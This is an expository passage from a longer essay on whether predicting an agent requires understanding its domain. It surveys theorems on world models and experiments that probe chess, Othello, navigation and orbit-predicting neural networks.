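| Martian | The calculation of the champion's brain | It has a copy of the agent |

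The condition about new positions excludes predictors that have memorized openings or small endgames.

A rough count shows why the amended premise is plausible. If a champion's moves followed no pattern, a predictor could only store them or guess. Storing one choice among 32 legal moves takes five bits. The largest model Ruoss and colleagues trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations had 270 million parameters, which at 16 bits each could store fewer than 900 million moves, while there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ chess positions. A predictor of that size that is right about most new positions has to use some regularity in how the champion's moves depend on the position. In difficult positions, the most important regularity is that champions tend to play moves that work, so something in the predictor has to keep track of what works.

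This is not a proof. Aaronson notes that mathematicians have shown that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, but ordinary chess has a board of fixed size. Perfect play there would take roughly 10⁶⁰ steps, which is far too many to carry out but still finite, so results about ever larger boards don't strictly apply. Someone might also find a shortcut for predicting a particular champion's moves that involves very little chess.

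Dennett makes a similar argument about brains. Making a system handle 10% more inputs, or recognize 10% more words, tends to make it many times more complicated inside. The brain avoids this while staying compact and fast, so he thinks it must represent things in an economical and extendable way. But he warns against assuming that its inner workings have the same structure as the beliefs and desires we use to predict people. Similarly, a model may need something that functions as chess knowledge without containing anything that corresponds to a pin or an exposed king.

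A method may replace domain knowledge in making predictions without amounting to understanding. The Babylonians successfully predicted eclipses using arithmetic, with limited memory and time and no copy of the moon to consult. Their arithmetic replaced astronomical knowledge for forecasting, but they couldn't learn from it what eclipses depend on.

A theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which Aaronson explains for philosophers, shows how little a predictor may need for success of this kind. Suppose you have a set of H possible rules, one of which is correct, and you find one that fits every example in a random sample. To be confident that it will be wrong about no more than a fraction ε of future cases, with at most a probability δ of being misled by the sample, you need

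m = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

examples. If each rule can be written in 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and about 70,000 examples are enough to get both ε and δ down to 1%. The guarantee is the same whether the rule describes causes or just happens to track them, as a barometer does.

Prediction learned from examples is reliable only if future cases come from the same source as the examples. Understanding is supposed to be useful even when they don't. If you tell a chess champion that bishops can no longer move backwards, the champion can start revising plans at once, because they know what each plan depended on. They can also explain a sacrifice to a pupil, or lose to a child on purpose without making it obvious. A predictor could match every move the champion makes in normal games without being able to do any of this.

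## What can be proved about predictors and world models

Thought experiments make it plausible that a predictor with limited resources needs something that functions like domain knowledge, but they can't prove it. A few mathematical results come closer to a proof. The most relevant one is about *world models*, which are internal models of a domain's states and of how actions change them. A chess player's world model might cover how the pieces move and how opponents usually reply.

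Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether capable agents need world models. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reject both positions. They think the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator never acts at random. A heater that is always on meets that description without modelling the weather. They prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, anyone who knows its policy can work out an accurate world model from it.

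### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The theorem applies to simple environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. An action may have several possible outcomes, with probabilities that never change. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A complete list of these probabilities is enough to simulate the environment, and Richens and colleagues count any good approximation to the list as a world model.

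The agent's policy gives an action for every goal and every history of what has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach some state at the next step, or to reach it eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

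The theorem applies to imperfect agents, regardless of how they were built or trained. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The proof uses goals that offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 30% of the time, and an observer wants to find out that figure from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

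- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The buttons only record which bet the robot has chosen, and in the proof they can be any two actions. There is no time limit, so the robot can always return to the door for another attempt. An optimal robot chooses the bet that is more likely to succeed.

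| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Blue |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The robot first presses red when k is 3, so the observer estimates that the door opens 3 times in 10. This works because the switch comes at the median number of openings, which is always close to 10P. The estimate is slightly imprecise, since a door that opened 33% of the time would lead to the same choices, but the observer can refine it by offering bets on more attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model. The observer only needs to see the robot's first action each time, not watch it push the door.

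### How accurate the recovered model is

The observer's estimate is less precise if the robot is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot can choose the worse bet as long as that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. When k is 2, it might press red, because 38% is more than half of 62%. When k is 3, it might press blue, because 35% is more than half of 65%. But it has to choose correctly when k is 1 or 4, so it first presses red when k is 2, 3 or 4, and the observer's estimate is between 20% and 40%.

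In general, Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. If P is 0.5 and n is 51, the limits are:

- for an optimal agent (δ = 0): √(0.5 / 50) = 0.10
- for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5: √(0.5 / 25) = 0.14

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but if that holds for goals up to depth 501, the limit is again 0.10. So even if an agent usually fails at long tasks, its policy must contain accurate information about its environment, provided the agent does reasonably well compared with the best possible one.

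The policy may contain no information about rare events. If the door opens only 1% of the time, there is a 78% chance that it won't open in 25 attempts. An optimal robot will therefore press red for every k, as it would if the door never opened. The observer would need bets on more attempts to tell the two doors apart.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked fairly well. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155.

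These agents planned with explicit world models they had learned in training. The experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's world model from its actions alone when the agent has one. The experiment doesn't test whether agents built without a world model acquire one. The remaining error is about as large as one would expect in the agents' own models. Training for 10,000 steps gives about 100 observations of each action in each state, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

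### From agents to predictors

The theorem is about agents, but we can infer a consequence for predictors that Richens and colleagues do not state. Suppose a predictor is always right about what the robot would do for every goal the procedure uses. It then computes the same policy as the robot for those goals, so an observer could run the procedure on its predictions of which button the robot would press and get the same estimate for the door. An exact predictor of such an agent therefore determines the same world model as the agent does.

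This requires correct predictions for goals the agent may never have had. A predictor trained on recordings of the robot's daily work might predict every recorded action correctly and still be wrong about the bets, which are out of distribution. Even a few errors can lead the observer to a wrong conclusion. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the robot would press red when k is 0, an observer who stops at the first red answer will conclude that the door never opens. The observer could reduce this risk by asking about every k and looking for the point where most of the answers change.

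The inference applies even to the predictors that seemed to understand nothing. A complete table of the robot's choices would determine how often the door opens, but the observer has to work out that number by comparing entries. Similarly, a shop's receipts determine which product sells best, even if nobody has added them up.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say the theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and that they can't make deeper claims about what the agent knows. Their work also appeared in conference proceedings as *General agents need world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and Abel. "Contain", from the other title, is the better word because "need" suggests that the agent relies on the model when it acts.

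The theorem is still relevant to understanding, because the recovered probabilities can be used to answer one kind of question about how things could be different, namely what would happen if the agent did something else. A policy that is good enough across enough goals contains at least approximate answers to all such questions. But a system can contain information that it has no way of using to answer a question, and showing that a trained network uses its information requires experiments on the network itself.

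### Agents with one goal, or only immediate goals

A chess engine has only one goal, winning. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Deep Blue or Stockfish, and its proof doesn't show that a perfect predictor of their moves must contain a world model. A single game of chess also fails another condition, because pawns never move backwards and a player can't return to most earlier positions.

The method could work with a grandmaster willing to bet. She might agree to open ten games the same way against the same opponent, and to bet either that he will give a certain reply at most k times or that he will give it more often. Her choices would show how often she expects that reply. But her ordinary games contain no such choices, so someone could predict every move in them without being able to predict how she would bet.

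Having many goals isn't enough either, if the agent has to achieve each one with its next action. Suppose the robot wants the door open at the next step and can either push or pull it. If pushing and pulling work equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they both work 10% of the time or 90%. Richens and colleagues' second theorem generalizes this. Even if an observer knows everything an optimal agent would do for immediate goals, each individual P could still be anything from 0 to 1.

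An observer who sees the robot choose between pushing and pulling can learn that the chosen action works at least as well as the other, but not how well either works. The bets on the door avoid this problem because both involve the same action. The robot has to compare the door opening with the door staying shut, and that comparison depends on P.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

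The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version of the theorem without either assumption.

If an agent chooses at random, its choices can reveal nothing about its knowledge. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide which button to press. Its overall chance of success is exactly 50%, because one of the two bets must succeed if it follows through. The best possible chance is at most 100%, so the robot's failure rate is always 0.5 or less, even though its choices contain no information about the door.

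Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The observer then looks at which button the agent is more likely to press. The estimate is less precise than before. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and an optimal agent, the limit on the error is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't choose at random. The original goals contain many alternatives because the door's openings can come in any order. For example, the door can open exactly 12 times in 25 attempts in more than five million ways. The simpler goals have only two alternatives, such as the door opening once or staying shut several times in a row.

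If a door opens 30% of the time, an optimal robot would rather bet that it opens on one try than that it fails four times in a row, which has a 24% chance. But the robot would rather bet on three failures in a row, which have a 34% chance, than on the door opening on one try. Only a door that opens between 28% and 32% of the time would lead to both choices, so two bets give the observer a good estimate of how often the door opens.

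The theorem still holds for agents that can't see everything, even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. The robot can press a button and then act at random. It will eventually push the door ten times by accident, though it may not find out that it has achieved the goal. Its chance of winning the bet is the same as if it had walked straight to the door each time.

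Cifuentes points out that in the original theorem, the agent doesn't have to move around intelligently after the first step. It only has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed. The goals in the proof are therefore close to direct questions about P, so it is less surprising that an agent that chooses well among them must have P roughly right. This makes the theorem weaker evidence about skill than it first appears, because an agent could pass every test in the proof and still be very slow at anything that requires finding its way around.

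The result might not hold for other kinds of goals. Cifuentes suggests that it could be false if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly, because acting at random would then be a poor strategy. It also fails for some agents whose goals are only about what they observe. If every state looks the same to an agent, it can achieve such goals perfectly even if its policy contains no information about the environment.

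### When the same behaviour fits two models

The theorem on world models lets an observer infer facts about the environment an agent already acts in from the agent's behaviour. Predicting the same agent in a changed environment is harder. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how much an observer can predict after seeing all of an agent's actions and their results in one environment.

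They assume that the agent has a causal model of its environment and chooses the decision that has the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer knows those effects too but can't look inside the agent.

Their main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient has a blood pressure reading, recorded as 0 or 1, and belongs to one of five equally common types, but nobody can see which. The table shows which treatments work for each type, and what two possible internal models imply would happen if a second drug set everyone's reading to 1.

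| Patient type | Usual reading | Works now | Reading fixed at 1, first model | Reading fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

Without the second drug, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system chooses B. The two models agree about this and every other result the observer could see, so the observer can't tell from the system's record which model it has. But the models disagree about patients who take the second drug. According to the first, A would work for 20% of them and B for 80%, so the system should still choose B. According to the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so the system should switch to A.

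The observer can still put bounds on B's advantage over A in the overall success rate. The 40% of patients who already have a reading of 1 won't be affected by the second drug. B works for all of them and A for half, which gives B an advantage of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The other 60% could all do better with A or all do better with B, so they could change B's advantage by anything from −0.6 to +0.6. Its total advantage is therefore between −0.4 and +0.8.

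Bellot and colleagues express this as two lower limits, −0.4 for B's advantage over A and −0.8 for A's advantage over B. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the lower limit for the other's advantage is above zero, and neither is here. If more than two-thirds of patients already had a reading of 1, with the same success rates among them, B's lower limit would be positive and the observer could be sure that the system would choose B. Behaviour in one environment is therefore a better guide to behaviour in another when the new situation was already common in the first.

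The range also depends on what else the observer knows. Seeing the agent in several environments can narrow it. If the observer allows for small errors in the system's beliefs about the original environment, the lower limits fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, either treatment's advantage could be as low as −1, and the observer can't rule out any choice.

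This is consistent with the theorem on world models. The probabilities that an observer can recover from a policy describe what happens in the environment as it is, and the two medical models give the same probabilities while differing on why patients recover. Richens and colleagues note that these probabilities usually don't show which of two correlated variables causes the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt is based on a stronger assumption, that the agent adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment, and shows that such an agent must have learned a causal model.

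A predictor's perfect record in one environment may be no help in another. In the medical example, a predictor trained on the system's past choices could match all of them and still have no basis for saying what the system will do for patients on the second drug. To predict that, it would need evidence about the system's causal beliefs, perhaps from examining how the system works.

Understanding the domain can sometimes fill gaps in the record. If a predictor knows how the second drug affects patients, and has good reason to think that the system knows it too, the predictor can work out the better treatment and expect the system to choose it. A change in the rules of chess, such as the ban on moving bishops backwards, is an easier case because its consequences follow from the new rules rather than from unknown facts about patients.

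### Why predictors with a wide range must be complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves an older theorem about prediction in general, without any agents or goals. The theorem covers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program could generate. A predictor is a program that receives the sequence so far and predicts the next digit. A predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

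Legg measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. He proved that for every n, a predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must have a complexity greater than n, give or take a constant that doesn't depend on n. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs when given the digits before it, starting from an empty sequence. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity greater than n. The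 predictor's complexity must therefore be greater than n minus a constant, which accounts for the added instructions.

The construction also shows that a target can defeat a predictor without being much more sophisticated, since it only needs a copy of the predictor and an instruction to do the opposite of what the copy predicts. This is another reason failing to predict an agent doesn't show that the agent is better than you at anything else.

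A predictor must be complex to learn a wide range of sequences, but a very simple one can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by 0s forever. It gets about half of the first million digits wrong and never makes another mistake. The sequence is complex because of its random beginning, but the predictor doesn't need to contain any information about those digits.

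Legg also described a predictor that is almost as simple as his theorem allows, and it works by brute force. It runs every program of length n or less and bases its prediction on one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs stop or get stuck, so the predictor needs a built-in count of those that will keep producing digits forever. It can then wait until enough programs have produced the digits it needs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a predictor with a wide enough range must understand a great deal.

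This predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, but it consists of a short set of instructions and one very large number. If n is 1,000, nearly all of its complexity comes from the number's thousand or so binary digits. The predictor has no knowledge of any particular subject and would be far too slow to use. Its complexity shows only that it contains a lot of incompressible information.

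Complexity in Legg's sense is a poor measure of understanding in other ways too. A long string of random digits is as complex as a string of that length can be, but it contains nothing to understand. Finding a short rule that replaces a long list of facts usually shows understanding, yet it makes a description less complex. Even the enormous table of Deep Blue's move in every position is no more complex than Deep Blue's program plus a few instructions for filling in the rows.

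The theorem also has little bearing on predicting a single champion, because it applies to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. Legg showed that a predictor for a single computable sequence never needs to be much more complex than the program that generates the sequence, since it can run a copy of that program, and the predictor may be far simpler. But he also proved that for every n there are individual sequences of complexity about n that no predictor of much lower complexity can learn. Nobody has shown whether a chess champion's moves are like those sequences, or whether a program much simpler than the champion could learn to predict them.

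## What tests of trained predictors have found

Theorems about what a predictor must contain don't show how a particular trained network makes its predictions. To find out, researchers have read or altered a network's internal numbers while it makes a prediction, given it cases unlike its training data, or retrained it briefly on a related task to see what it can reuse from its earlier training. A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, even when both involve the same game.

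### The board inside the Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in games of random legal moves. The network received only a list of the squares played so far, without the rules or any view of the board.

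Li and colleagues then trained *probes*, small models that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers, to classify each square as black, white or empty. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), probes that could combine the numbers in complicated ways classified about 88% to 98% of squares correctly. *Linear* probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers, classified about 76% to 79% correctly.

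The linear result is less impressive than it looks, because *How High Is 0.6?* gives figures implying that remembering who placed each disc, while ignoring every change of colour, would give the right answer about 80% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the probes had been trained to label discs as black or white. With the labels changed to match the network's representation, a linear probe classified 98.6% of squares correctly in the 2026 measurements.

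A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers as if one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions then mostly fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with simpler alterations. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. It also meets part of the working definition of understanding, since the network correctly predicts which moves would be legal if a disc were different.

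The network does not follow the rules of the game perfectly. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by the 58th move. The network also seems to track the board through many narrow rules, a method that Jennifer Lin and colleagues (2024) called "a bag of heuristics". According to Cao and colleagues, Lin's team found a neuron that responds to a move that traps discs and helps to update the discs' colour.

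Since the players moved at random, the network had only the rules to learn. The experiments show that a predictor can develop an internal representation of the board without being given one, but they can't show whether a predictor of expert moves learns why those moves are good.

### Looking ahead in Leela's network

The chess engine Leela provides a better test of that. Its network suggests moves, and its search examines what could follow them, spending most of its time on the moves that turn out well. The network then trains to predict how the search divided its time. Leela plays better with the search than the network does alone, so the network is learning to predict a stronger player than itself.

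After training, the network can choose a move without any search. It might do this by recognizing types of position in which a certain move tends to work, or by looking ahead to later moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead on puzzles that Leela's network could solve and a weaker network couldn't. Each solution began with a move by Leela, a reply by the opponent and a second move by Leela.

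Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the list for one square with the list from a slightly different position and recorded how much this reduced the probability of the correct first move. The reduction was unusually large for the square where Leela's second move would land, which would be hard to explain if the network were only matching the current position to familiar patterns. A probe could also identify the second move from the network's internal numbers 92% of the time.

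*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Diogo Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one continuation. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

These results support the modest version of premise 3, that a predictor with limited resources needs something that functions as domain knowledge. The target chooses moves by examining what they lead to, and the network has learned to do some of this itself. But Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where looking ahead was likely to help. In a quiet position with many reasonable moves, the network may rely much more on patterns.

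### Information that a network doesn't use

A network that represents the board correctly can still make moves that are illegal on that board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves. The models with the most training data chose legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of test cases. Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play Black against an opponent that tried only to make it break the rules. The opponent always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

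One model was trained on 16 million human games. After ten familiar opening moves, the opponent forced it into an illegal move in just under 40% of games. This rose to 67% when games began with 20 random moves instead, and to 86% with 60. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games even after a familiar start. The test on ordinary games missed these failures because it rarely reached the positions where they happen.

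Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose moves to confuse a probe reading the board from the model's internal numbers. They then checked whether the model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe had read. For the model trained on human games, only 19% would have been. In the other 81% of cases, the information in the network was good enough to rule out the move, but the model still played it. Training the models to report the board as well as predict moves made almost no difference to how often they made illegal moves.

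Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards read by their probes have little or no causal role in most of the models' predictions. That may be too strong, because their probes read only the network's last layer. A network could use the board in its middle layers to work out which moves are possible, and the board could still be readable in the last layer after it had stopped affecting the prediction. Researchers altered the Othello network at earlier stages of its calculations. The two results may therefore differ because of where the researchers looked as well as because of a difference between the networks.

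A network might ignore information it has if using it would barely reduce the error on the training data, since training adjusts the network to reduce that error. For example, the habit of recapturing on the square where the opponent just took a piece can already be right nearly every time, so the network gains very little from checking its choice against the board.

Learning to predict something can also improve performance for reasons unrelated to the predictions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what it would see after each action in a text game about household tasks. They rewarded one version for matching what happened, another for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and a third by coin flip.

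| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Unrelated observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% |

The version trained on unrelated observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but completed three times as many tasks. All three trained versions compared possible actions more often and spent less time stuck in loops, which probably explains most of the improvement. When Che and colleagues stopped giving the models a list of available actions, the trained version that predicted most accurately completed the fewest tasks of the three. If an agent gets better at both predicting and acting, better prediction may therefore not be the cause of its better actions.

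### Chess positions unlike the training data

Researchers can also test a predictor by changing the cases it is given instead of its internal numbers. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move. They used the same positions as the Stockfish-trained transformers of 2024, but first removed every position with a combination of pieces that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions were therefore out of distribution for the network.

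The table shows how often the network's move was legal, how often it was Stockfish's first choice, and how often it was among Stockfish's top ten. The last column leaves out positions with too few moves to fill a top ten.

| Positions | Legal | First choice | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Out-of-distribution puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
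| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Puzzles are easier to match because they usually have only one good move, so the fair comparison for the 67.7% is the network's 70.5% on ordinary puzzles, not the 56.3%. The unfamiliar pieces therefore lowered its match rate by less than three percentage points. Its only illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were four with pinned pieces, which can't move because they are shielding their own king. Another 338 of these puzzles had a pinned piece, and the network chose a legal move in all of them.

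The low figures further down the table are harder to interpret, because several moves may be equally good. When Mészáros and colleagues had a newer version of Stockfish choose moves in 100 of the ordinary test positions, it matched the older version's recorded choices in only 63. A match rate of 56.3% is therefore quite close to what one could hope for from a very strong player.

Many first moves are reasonable in Chess960 (also called Fischer random chess), so a low rate of exact matches is unsurprising. But the top-ten figure of 88.8% is not impressive, since there are at most 20 legal first moves and Stockfish and the network mostly choose from about 12 of them.

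The same problem is worse on the most extreme boards, where White has between 3 and 15 knights and at least two rooks, while Black has only a king. Nearly any sensible move should keep a winning position, so the network could disagree with Stockfish 98% of the time and still be winning. Having it play out the positions would be a better test. The figure for legal moves doesn't have this problem. The network moved legally nine times in ten on boards that look nothing like its training data, which suggests that it learned how each piece moves, independently of the positions in which it usually saw that piece.

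Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games on Lichess. It reached a rating of 1550 in standard chess at the fastest speed (better than 48.5% of players), 1571 in Chess960 (better than 42.9%) and 1178 in Horde (better than 8.4%). In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

Judging by its Lichess ratings, the network played Chess960 almost as well as standard chess, but against weakened versions of Stockfish it scored 61% in standard chess and only 36% in Chess960. Against a similar engine in Horde, it scored 15%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so both get weaker when the pieces start in unusual places. Stockfish calculates in the same way wherever the pieces start.

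On this evidence, the network learned the rules well enough to apply them to new positions, but much of its strategy worked only in familiar ones. It still won 76 of 250 games of Horde as Black. Capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too, so these wins don't show that the network recognized its new objective.

### A street map with impossible streets

A predictor can be right nearly every time without a consistent model of its domain, which is easier to see in navigation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Given a starting point and a destination, the models produced routes in which nearly every turn was possible.

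Vafa, Chen and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the map these routes implied. If two journeys reach the same junction by different roads and have the same destination, anyone using a map would accept the same onward routes after both. The models often accepted a route after one journey and rejected it after the other. A map drawn to fit their routes included streets that don't exist, some crossing over other streets where the real city has no flyover.

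This mattered when a model was forced off its route. Vafa, Chen and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's turn with another legal one, as if the driver had met a closed road. When they did this at just 1% of turns, a model trained on the shortest routes completed about two-thirds of its journeys, down from nearly all. A model trained on random journeys did much better, probably because it had seen far more ways of reaching each junction.

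The same study found a similar difference in Othello. As Cao and colleagues describe it, a network trained on championship games treated the same board differently when it arose from different openings. Replacing a small share of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid, whereas the network trained on random games did better. This is a difficulty for the argument that prediction requires understanding, because training only on positions that experts reach may do less to make a network learn the rules properly than training on random games.

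### Retraining a network that predicts orbits

A network might also contain knowledge that its usual task doesn't reveal. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore proposed retraining a predictor on small amounts of data from new tasks and examining how it generalizes. They call this an *inductive bias probe*, because a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favor some generalizations over others when the data fit many of them. The probe tests how the whole network learns, unlike the probes that read a network's internal numbers.

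Vafa and colleagues use planetary motion as their main example. Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law, or only a description of the orbits like Kepler's.

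Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Planets move only a little between observations, so guessing that each planet stays where it is could also do well, but the transformer's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that guess.

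Next, they retrained the network to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force F between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between them, r:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

When Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then retrained it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five did not include distance, although in Newton's law the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

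For comparison, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law all five times, so it can find the law when the predictions are good enough.

Vafa and colleagues say that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample, but the evidence doesn't quite show this. All five samples came from the same retrained network, and a program searching for a formula to fit erratic predictions could easily find a different one each time. The result does show that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, so retraining didn't bring out any Newtonian knowledge it might have had.

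The test may have asked for something the network could not know, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Even Newton could not have worked out the mass, or the force, from the planet's positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true forces from each system they tested, from which someone who knew Newton's law could work out the missing constant. In a separate test, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, was simpler but still wrong.

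Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a similar test. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Their estimates of the other forces were mostly poor. The models had certainly read Newton's law many times, so it is more likely that they didn't recognize that it applied. Later models might do better, and so might these if told what the numbers meant.

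### How changes in training changed the result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced some of the orbit network's trouble to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. At the start of training, nothing indicated to the network that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and a network that represents positions poorly can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

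Liu and colleagues trained new networks that received positions as ordinary numbers. In these networks, small errors built up quickly when a network continued from its own predictions, and the predicted orbit sometimes ran into the sun. To prevent this, they added random errors to the positions during training, so the network learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. DAgger helps driving models in much the same way.

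They also varied how many past positions the network could see, and used linear probes to look inside it for the size and shape of the ellipse, which Kepler's approach requires, and the force at each moment, which Newton's requires. The table shows approximately how much of the variation in each the probes accounted for (R²).

| Past positions available | Shape of the orbit | Force |
|---|---|---|
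| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse and continue along it. With only two, it had too little of the curve to do this well, and the probes found the force almost perfectly. The same type of network can therefore come closer to Kepler's description of the orbit's shape or to Newton's account of the force, depending on how many positions it is given.

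It is less surprising than it sounds that the force appears in the second case. If a planet moved in a straight line at constant speed, its next position would be twice its current position minus its previous one. Gravity bends the path, and over a short interval Δt,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)².

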